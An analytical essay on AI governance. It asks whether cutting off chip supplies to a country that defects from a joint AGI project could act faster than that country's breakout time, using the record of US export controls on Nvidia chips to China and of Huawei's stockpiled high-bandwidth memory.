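# Chip cutoffs and AGI breakout: how fast compute denial works compared with the time a defector needs

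## The two times being compared

A joint AGI project is a proposed arrangement in which several governments develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and promise not to develop it separately. None exists yet, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains one of the more detailed plans. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries whose firms supply essential parts of the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban frontier training runs (the largest of their day) anywhere outside the project. Forethought defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them.

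If one member of the agreement, the defector, leaves and races for AGI alone, the others could respond with a cutoff, in which they stop selling it AI chips, the inputs for making chips, and computing services. Whether the cutoff works depends on two durations. The denial lag is the time from the decision to cut off the defector until its computing power is materially lower than it would otherwise have been. Breakout time is the time the defector needs, counted from the breach, to reach the capability the agreement was meant to keep shared or prevent.

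### Why a late penalty deters little

Forethought raises the chip threat as a way for smaller countries to get the United States to join the project. They could refuse to supply it with AI processors or the machines that make them, and they could still make that threat once the project was running. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (the nuclear inspectorate and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining an allied project, so losing that access is the obvious penalty for leaving.

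How well the threat of a chip cutoff deters cheating depends on how soon the cutoff would take effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two governments that have agreed to pause AI development. Each scores 2.5 if both comply. A government that secretly advances scores 3.2 if it meets no response, but if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both enter an open race and score 1.0. If p is the chance of a timely response, cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which falls below 2.5 once p passes 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A response can therefore deter cheating without being certain. But if every possible response comes too late, p is zero and cheating scores higher than complying, because Gan's game allows no punishment after a successful breakout. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values underneath them. The response in the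 game is a resumed race, but the same arithmetic applies to a chip cutoff.

If AGI is a large economic prize, a late cutoff can still hurt a country that has built it, because the country needs a great many chips to put AGI to work. The cutoff matters much less if AGI brings what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody could then enforce a trade penalty against that country. An actor with this advantage could dominate the world, and no other could effectively challenge it.

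A cutoff that only slows the defector may be enough if the temptation to defect is already modest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a calculation in which both sides value winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. A perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. Anything that makes it harder to build a large lead also lowers the value of defecting. The result depends on these inputs, and would be different for a government that felt certain of winning.

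### Chips, and the few firms that make them

Compute means both the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and the specialised chips that supply it. An AI chip contains one or more dies (single pieces of processed silicon) in one package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that supplies data quickly enough to keep the dies from idling. Chip models differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing performance.

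*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility, and puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. By comparison, Belfield projected in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of H100e and five gigawatts of electricity, the output of the largest nuclear power plants.

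The supply of these chips depends on very few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the HBM. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

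The concentration of chip suppliers makes a cutoff easy to order, but how fast it works depends on where in the supply chain they cut. A defector that rents computing power abroad loses it as soon as the provider closes the account. If suppliers stop selling finished chips, the defector misses its next delivery. Stopping memory sales hurts only when the local chipmaker's stockpile runs out, and withholding a lithography machine today reduces the output of a factory that might have opened a year or more from now. Forethought's membership list leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, so the founders would need an outsider's agreement to stop TSMC's deliveries directly.

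### Stock and inflow

A cutoff stops inflow, the chips the defector gains per month or year from every source. It leaves running the installed stock, the chips the defector already has and can operate.

Even a perfect cutoff therefore has a denial lag, and its length depends on how fast the defector's compute was growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If all deliveries to a defector on that path stopped today, its compute would be 11% below trend after one month, 29% below after three, and 50% below after six. If half the blocked chips still got through by smuggling, rental or substitution (a leak rate of 50%), the shortfall at six months would be 25%. Research slows by less than compute falls. In Gan's model, four times the research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so a defector with half its planned chips would still work at about 71% of its planned speed.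 No natural threshold marks when a shortfall becomes "material", and much of the disagreement about chip controls comes from people using different thresholds.

Barnett and Scher note that halting the production of new compute might not prevent some of the activities that worry them, because the chips that already exist may be enough. They add that if AI systems able to automate AI research exist, breakout times "may be very short, even given limited compute", and that governments might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones.

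To stop a defector from using chips it already has, the other members need some control over the machines. Forethought proposes spreading the project's data centres across the founding countries, with half of the capacity in the United States, and fitting them with kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

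### Breakout, from uranium to AI

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the common meaning of breakout time as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, which analysts usually take as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or four of plutonium. The measure dominated argument over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Before an interim agreement in 2013, estimates were two to three months. The limits in the 2015 deal raised that to about twelve months, which supporters defended as giving other countries time to respond. By June 2020, a year after Iran began to exceed the limits, estimates had fallen to three to six months.

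Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argued in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from just before the 2015 deal, that the buffer must cover both the time needed to detect cheating and the time needed to act on it. If Iran cheated openly, he expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks and the agency's governing board to need another week or two. If Iran hid its work, laboratory samples would take at least two months and a second round at least one more, which he estimated would leave three or four months to act.

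His figures also show that a stockpile shortens breakout time. With about 9,000 working centrifuges, Iran would have needed six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but three months starting from the low-enriched uranium it had already stored.

Barnett and Scher apply the term to AI, defining breakout time as the time a country would take to develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities, probably in violation of agreements or monitoring. They ask, for instance, how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip in secret or build a covert data centre. In the comparison with uranium enrichment, installed chips resemble centrifuges because they keep working and the defector does not use them up. Trained models are closer to partly enriched uranium because much of the work has already been done. A defector might leave a joint project with both, which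 is presumably why Forethought wants to encrypt the models and divide the pieces among the founding members.

Heinonen's breakdown needs one more term for chips, the denial lag, because a cutoff takes time to have an effect after it is decided. A cutoff can affect the outcome only if detection time, decision time and denial lag add up to less than breakout time. Even an instant, airtight cutoff fails if the defector can reach AGI with the chips it has already installed.

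Suppliers might get a head start if a defector withdraws openly, because many treaties require a period of notice, but a member that cheats in secret gives none. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the notice period with the time an outsider would need to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

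### Where the race ends

Breakout time can be estimated only for a specific endpoint. Writers on AI use several, and "transformative capability" can mean any of them. The nearest is the automation of AI research. Gan begins with the Automated Coder, a model that automates machine learning engineering. Full automation of AI research also includes choosing and designing experiments. The next endpoint is AI that surpasses top human experts, and Gan's later milestone is a model better than human scientists in every domain. Barnett and Scher reserve "artificial superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

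The time between these milestones may be short. In Gan's baseline, which borrows its timing from a published scenario, getting from the Automated Coder to the expert-surpassing model takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of that progress happens in the last three months. Scher and colleagues think that once AI conducts AI research, substantially superhuman systems could follow within months or a few years, so they would stop development before AGI capable of that research exists.

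Whether a breakout succeeds can depend on how success is defined. In one of Gan's simulations, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, and the one that is six months behind cheats from the first day. It matches the leader's frozen capability after 12 months. If success means taking the lead, the breakout has succeeded by then and a response in month 13 is too late. But the leader restarts on schedule in month 36 and reaches the expert-surpassing model first, in month 39.6, because the cheater's own research is much slower. The cheating therefore fails if success means building that model first.

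Nuclear analysts had the same debate earlier. Greg Thielmann argued that the narrow definition did not cover the whole path to a weapon, and proposed "effective breakout", the time to build a credible arsenal. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, cited by the Arms Control Association, estimated that Iran would need six months to produce enough material for a bomb but about two years to build one.

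### China as a test case

There is no record of a chip cutoff against a defector from a joint AI project. The available evidence comes from US controls on chip sales to China since 2022, but China has never belonged to such a project, broken an AGI pact or hosted members' data centres.

The controls were also milder than a sudden, complete cutoff by every supplier. They covered only some chips, and the US government signalled restrictions in advance and relaxed them more than once. Each of these differences probably makes denial look slower in the Chinese record than it would be in a complete cutoff. Buyers who expect a ban stockpile chips, but a defector planning its exit could do the same, so the effect of early warning may not disappear.

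Other differences have the opposite effect. China has had years to build its own chip industry, but it started behind and had no access to the best foreign equipment. A defector from a joint project would start with its share of the newest chips and with staff who know the project's methods. If the defector were the United States, half the project's data centres would be on its territory, and Nvidia and Micron would be domestic companies. The allies could then cut off only Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and whatever Taiwan agreed to withhold.

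## Nvidia's sales to China under US controls since 2022

The most direct cutoff is to stop selling finished chips, and the US government has tried this on China in stages. Since 2022 it has restricted Nvidia's sales there three times and loosened the restrictions twice. Before the controls, China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. At that time Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI.

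### Two bans and the chips that got round them

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that the company now needed a licence to sell China the A100, its leading AI chip, or the faster H100, which was about to succeed it. A general rule followed on 7 October and also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that officials had watched AI systems improve as training runs grew, and expected that access to the best chips would determine who could build the next systems.

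The rule applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling to China. The A800 was available by November 2022 as a replacement for the A100, and the H800 replaced the H100 in March 2023. Both kept the originals' speed at AI calculations, so an H800 still counts as a full H100e. The slower links mattered mainly in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly share results.

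On 17 October 2023 the US government removed data links from its test for restricted chips and set limits based on processing performance alone, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. Buyers were supposed to have 30 days to take deliveries, but six days later the government told Nvidia to apply the rule at once.

Nvidia's next compliant chip, the H20, reached Chinese buyers in 2024, and this time the company had to reduce processing speed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the H200, which Nvidia released for other markets in 2024, is almost six times as powerful. (Hopper is Nvidia's name for the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.) But the H20 kept fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

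Blablová and Rahman report that roughly one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. The 2023 rule had ended H800 sales, so the H20 probably made up most of the total. If each H20 counts as a sixth of an H100, a million H20s would equal about 170,000 H100e.

### The H20 loses its market

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 as well. Orders stopped, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, and in July the company announced that the government would grant the licences.

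Sales did not recover. The administration wanted 15% of the proceeds but had published no regulation requiring it by late August, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had left the H20 out of its forecast. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Those issues persisted, partly because Beijing had begun to object. By October Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip. IFP thought the regulators wanted either to make room for domestic chips or to bargain for better American ones.

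Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call on the website VectorShift. Its total revenue that quarter was $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025; Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar year). Legal sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China had therefore fallen almost to nothing, but this took about three years from the first ban, and Beijing contributed to the decline.

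### The H200: permission without deliveries

In December 2025, a month after refusing to let China have Blackwell chips, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule implementing the decision on 13 January 2026 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. Under the rule, officials judge each licence application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it, as before.

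The sales came with heavy conditions. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the main ones. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders and that total shipments to China would stay below half of what US customers received. Each chip had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on its way from Taiwan, which allowed the US government to charge a 25% tariff. Even so, some researchers expected the rule to let just under a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026.

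On 24 February 2026, a Commerce official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the same committee that shipments had started but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, the South China Morning Post reported.

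Nvidia's August outlook assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, but the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that the shipments had stopped. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. Nvidia also did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

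About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story. One source said that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July officials had reportedly told firms to expect permits for fewer than 200,000 in total, and to use Chinese processors for running models. Tang and Tran describe a "70:30" ratio, under which Beijing reportedly requires a minimum purchase of domestic chips for some import permits.

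A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with a sales figure of $2.4 billion. At about $31,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that sum would buy about 77,000 chips. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the 600,000 as sales, or one of the numbers is wrong. If the count is right, a warehouse district in Hong Kong holds the computing power of about 600,000 H100s, more than three times that of a million H20s.

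Chinese firms have gone back to buying chips that fall below the US export limits. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that Nvidia can export, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

### Where the time went

The three US restrictions give a rough measure of how long officials took to impose and fix a rule and how long Nvidia took to design around it.

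| Chips restricted | Time until the ban applied | Time until Nvidia had a legal replacement | Time until Washington's next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 (August 2022) | None | About ten weeks for the A800, seven months for the H800 | 14 months, when it banned the replacements |
| A800 and H800 (October 2023) | Six days | Some months, for the H20 | 18 months, when it restricted the H20 |
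| H20 (April 2025) | None | No comparable chip before the ban ended | Three months, when it promised licences |

The US could put a ban into force almost immediately by sending a letter to one company. Nvidia found a way round the 2022 rule in weeks, but the government took more than a year to block it. The H20 was then on the market for well over a year before Washington restricted it. Enforcement also depends on what else a government wants from the other side. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report cited in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had put off tougher limits before a visit to China.

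Nvidia could redesign its chips to comply because the rules set a performance limit and allowed anything below it. Members of a joint project who wanted to punish a defector could ban every AI chip, and no redesign would get around that. This would remove most of the delay in the table. It would also remove revenue that gave Nvidia a reason to lobby for looser rules, although Nvidia would presumably lobby harder against a total ban.

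Nvidia's sales to China took longer to restart than to stop. Seven months after Trump cleared the H200 for sale there, "very few" had shipped. If a cutoff works mainly as a threat, this is a problem because a defector that gives in and returns to the project cannot count on chip sales resuming quickly.

### How long the old chips stay useful

The third delay comes from chips the buyer already owns, so suppliers cannot shorten it by writing better rules. IFP found that recent generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years on average. Blablová and Rahman date the A100 to 2020 and the H100 to 2022. At that average, the A800, which is an A100 with slower links, would remain in use for frontier training until about 2024, and the H800 until about 2026. A Chinese lab that bought H800s in September 2023, a few weeks before the ban, could therefore expect to train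 competitive models on them for around three years after it.

A fast-growing defector would be in a similar position. If its compute had been doubling every six months, half of it would be less than six months old at the cutoff. If it had been buying the newest generation, most of those chips would have about three years of frontier use left.

The four-year figure is an average from a period when Nvidia released a new generation every two or three years. It now releases one roughly every year, and IFP expects chips to leave frontier training sooner as a result. But both the average and the forecast describe labs that can buy newer chips. A lab without that access would keep its old chips running and accept higher electricity bills and slower work. Hopper chips were not obsolete at the end of 2025, when 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters (large groups of linked chips)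 still used mainly that generation.

After a year without deliveries, a defector whose compute had been doubling every six months would have a quarter of the compute it had planned, even though all its old chips still worked. It could still go ahead on schedule with training runs planned for its existing machines, but not with runs that needed the missing deliveries.

### The compute gap

In October 2025 IFP put the US advantage in installed AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one. The gap in new chips is much wider because China makes so few of its own. IFP estimates that if no American chips reached China in 2026, legally or otherwise, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China. The range depends on whether developers can make full use of a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that Blackwell chips support.

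IFP's earlier estimate of 31 to one is sensitive to small leaks. IFP expected US firms to produce 6.89 million chips in 2026, counted in units of the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip. US buyers would take three-quarters of these, or about 5.17 million, and China would make 167,000, which gives the ratio of 31. If smugglers diverted 4% of the American output, China would gain another 276,000 and the ratio would drop to 11.7. In IFP's December figures, unlimited sales of the H200 would reduce the lead to between 6.7 and about 1.3.

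It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls, but IFP's scenarios allow a crude comparison. If China could buy a scaled-down Blackwell chip and took 26% of Nvidia's output, as it did before 2022, the American lead in new compute would be 4.0 to one. With a ban and some smuggling, it would be 11.7 to one, so the ban roughly triples the lead.

That estimate is doubtful. Beijing now limits purchases itself, as the chips in Hong Kong show, so Chinese firms might not buy at the old rate even if Washington allowed it. In the other direction, IFP's figure for Chinese production already reflects earlier controls on chipmaking equipment. Miller points out that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. He thinks SMIC would probably have become the world's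 second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The American lead might then be much smaller than four to one. American spending on data centres has also grown enormously since 2022, which would presumably have widened the gap even without controls.

### The model gap

The gap in capability between US and Chinese models is far smaller than the gap in hardware. In a July 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Miller found no significant difference on technical benchmarks and concluded that the chip restrictions had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have since estimated that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download, many of them Chinese) trail the frontier by months rather than years. Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, and the institute's estimate covers only cyber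 tasks.

The small gap in 2025 does not show that chips matter less than the controls assume. Miller was writing only about three months after the H20 freeze, and models such as R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had come out before the freeze. Their developers had been able to buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch's data were trained on Western hardware. The gap is therefore much better evidence about controls with large openings than about a complete cutoff.

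Chinese developers also had the advantage of following American labs. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a country with a fifth of its rival's compute would work at about 45% of its rival's speed and fall a further 13 months behind over two years. The actual lag seems to be shorter, probably in part because Chinese labs could copy methods that American labs had already shown to work. A defector that was ahead of everyone else would have nobody to copy, though its staff would bring the joint project's methods with them.

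Scarcity may also have improved Chinese research. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that labs such as DeepSeek adapted by making their models more efficient. If so, Chinese models might have been better without the controls, because their developers would have had more chips, or they might have been more wasteful. One country's record is not enough to tell which.

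Limits on compute may first restrict how widely a country can use its models. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, it had to restrict access for paying developers, presumably because it had too few chips to serve them. But the evidence was mixed, because media reports at the time suggested that as much as 80% of China's AI chips stood idle, often in badly run state-backed data centres.

### Miller and the critics

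Miller (2025) concludes that the controls gave the United States a commanding lead in hardware. In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he cited median estimates that China's capacity to make advanced chips would be under 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027. He warned that large sales of advanced chips to China would undermine the lead.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues instead in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) that banning sales gives Chinese firms both a motive and a protected market to replace American suppliers. It expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match the H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost. ITIF supports controls on chipmaking equipment, as Miller does, so the two disagree about finished chips.

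ITIF's forecast for Huawei's 910C was too optimistic. On paper the chip has about three-quarters of the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, and in DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60%, according to Blablová and Rahman. Volume is the larger problem, because the US Commerce Secretary said Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China legally imported about a million from Nvidia in 2024. ITIF also called Nvidia's H20 "comparable" to the H100, which is fair for memory, but the H20's processing speed is far lower.

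The best figure supporting ITIF's position comes from Huang, who said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to 50%. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a ban on Nvidia's better chips would explain part of the drop, but the figure is still evidence that Chinese buyers were switching to other suppliers.

Later prices are a fairer test of the speed of substitution. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server in China cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. If domestic chips had quickly replaced Nvidia's, the price should have been stable or falling. Strong demand for AI explains some of the increase, but Chinese firms would hardly pay so much if Huawei could supply an equivalent. The increase therefore supports Miller's view on this point.

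The sales record gives less support to the idea, which ITIF's case also relies on, that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on American ones. Washington permitted sales of the H20 and then the H200, and both times Beijing held purchases down. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy does not appear to be changing China's push for self-sufficiency. ITIF could reply that Beijing had already learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American goodwill, and nothing in the record rules that out.

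Chatham House makes a different objection, that smuggling and more efficient software weaken any control that relies on hardware alone. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing power, and Miller accepts that Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier, but they disagree about how much the hardware lead is worth. Miller's answer depends on his view of AI. He told the Senate that he doubted there would be an AGI threshold and expected AI to matter through gradual use across the economy, where a country with few chips is at a lasting disadvantage.

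A defector from a joint AGI project would be betting on the threshold that Miller doubts. It would need enough compute to reach AGI once, and could leave serving millions of users until later. By that measure, the Chinese record weakens the case for relying on a cutoff, because Chinese labs stayed close to the frontier with a fraction of the hardware. But if AI systems do much of the research, reaching AGI may itself require running them on a large scale, and IFP argues that the lead in total compute would then matter more than it has so far.

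## Huawei's AI chips: stockpiled parts and domestic production

As Nvidia's legal sales in China dwindled, Chinese buyers turned to Huawei, now the country's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei had good reason to expect to lose its foreign suppliers, so it stockpiled foreign parts while it could and moved production to Chinese factories as those parts ran low. Its Ascend chips are the best available evidence of how long a prepared target can withstand a cutoff, because analysts have estimated how many parts Huawei had and how fast it used them.

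### What goes into an Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, combines two logic dies, which do the calculations, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack holds 16 gigabytes and consists of memory dies connected by vertical wires. A packaging firm places the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. The older 910B has one logic die and half the memory, so it counts as roughly half a 910C.

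The part that runs out first limits how many chips Huawei can make. Each chip needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so if Huawei has D dies and M stacks, and a share y of the assembled packages work, it can make at most y × min(D/2, M/8) chips. If it had 3 million dies and 4 million stacks, the memory would be enough for 500,000 packages, which would use 1 million dies and leave 2 million unused. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's production assumes that 80% of packages work, which would give 400,000 chips.

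Suppliers who want to stop production can therefore concentrate on one part, and HBM is a good candidate. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM wafers, and HBM makes up about half the cost of producing an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula (2026) in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Chinese officials also seem to have considered HBM the scarcest part. In trade talks in 2025 they asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, and the request did not cover lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

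### The stockpiles

SMIC struggled at first to make Ascend dies in volume. Huawei made up the shortfall with more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which Patel and colleagues describe as a violation of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers (the silicon discs that dies are cut from) through an intermediary in 2024 for roughly $500 million. If the two estimates describe the same purchases, each die cost Huawei about $170. At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs if none were lost in packaging.

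The memory stockpile was larger and Huawei built it faster. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced restrictions on selling advanced HBM to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, 7 million of them between those two dates, and that other suppliers brought the stockpile to about 13 million. Grunewald and Akula add that the US government signalled the controls for nine months before announcing them.

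SemiAnalysis calculated that 13 million HBM stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs. It expected the TSMC dies to last until about the middle of 2026, by which time SMIC would be making enough to replace them. Memory had no such replacement. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that the foreign HBM would run out by the end of that year, and that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026. They forecast that without more foreign memory, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026.

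They also estimated how much the controls reduced Huawei's output. With enough memory for every die, Huawei would have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is hard to believe as a forecast of Huawei's output without controls, because five million 910Cs need 40 million HBM stacks, three times the whole stockpile, and the world was short of HBM that year.

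### When the memory ran out

Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and, as a median estimate, 1.5 million in 2026, which matches what Huawei reportedly told the Wall Street Journal's sources it expected to ship. Output therefore rose in the year when SemiAnalysis had expected it to fall. (The US Commerce Department's figure of at most 200,000 AI chips for 2025 looks far too low beside either estimate.)

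The rise came from a change in design. Half of the 2026 chips are a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower, more plentiful memory of the type found in phones and laptops instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered this option and dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei reduced the drawback by designing the 950PR for processing the user's prompt, a stage that involves a lot of calculation but comparatively little traffic to and from memory. Generating the answer needs far more memory traffic, so Huawei kept its scarce HBM for the chips that do that.

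The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million. The last column is calculated from Epoch's measure, in which a 950 is about 0.5 H100e and a 910C just under 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | What remained of the stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
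| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Across all four rows, Huawei made about 880,000 H100e in 2026, up by about half from roughly 580,000 in 2025, if SemiAnalysis had the 2025 mix of chips right. If Huawei's output had doubled every six months, as Gan assumes compute does, it would have quadrupled. Production of chips with HBM fell slightly, from 580,000 H100e to about 500,000, of which only 120,000 depended on Chinese HBM.

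Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and used 7.6 million of them in late 2024 and 2025, leaving 2.8 million at the start of 2026. If the earlier use took about 14 months, Huawei was using about 540,000 stacks a month, and the remainder would have lasted until about June 2026. Smuggled memory may have made the supply last until the end of August. On these estimates, the denial lag for HBM was about 18 to 21 months from the announcement, roughly half a year longer than SemiAnalysis had expected.

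More than half of that lag came from shipments made after the announcement, because Washington gave exporters four weeks to comply. Huawei's share of the 7 million stacks that Samsung sent in December 2024 would be 5.6 million, enough for ten months of use. Grunewald and Akula conclude that future controls should come with as little notice as possible, even if that loses some support from allies.

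A defector that increased chip production faster would use up the same stockpile sooner. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks were enough for 19 months at a steady rate of use, but would have lasted only ten months if its chip production had doubled every six months.

Prices confirm that the shortage had arrived by the summer of 2026. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September, reports that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). A 910C board cost over 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year. HBM was scarce everywhere, so part of the increase was not due to the controls. But the same sources said that Chinese buyers typically paid several times as much for grey-market HBM as buyers elsewhere, which a worldwide shortage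 would not explain.

By November the shortage had also reached Huawei's next product. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Huawei had told some customers its forthcoming Ascend 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) notes that The Next Web had not verified the report, which relies on anonymous dealers and contains no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix both said they follow the export rules.

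### Making dies without extreme ultraviolet light

A chip factory prints patterns on silicon by shining light through a mask, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The finest patterns need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. SMIC has none because the Dutch government blocked its purchase in 2019. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which have to print a single layer in several passes to make fine lines. The extra passes slow the factory and cause more defects.

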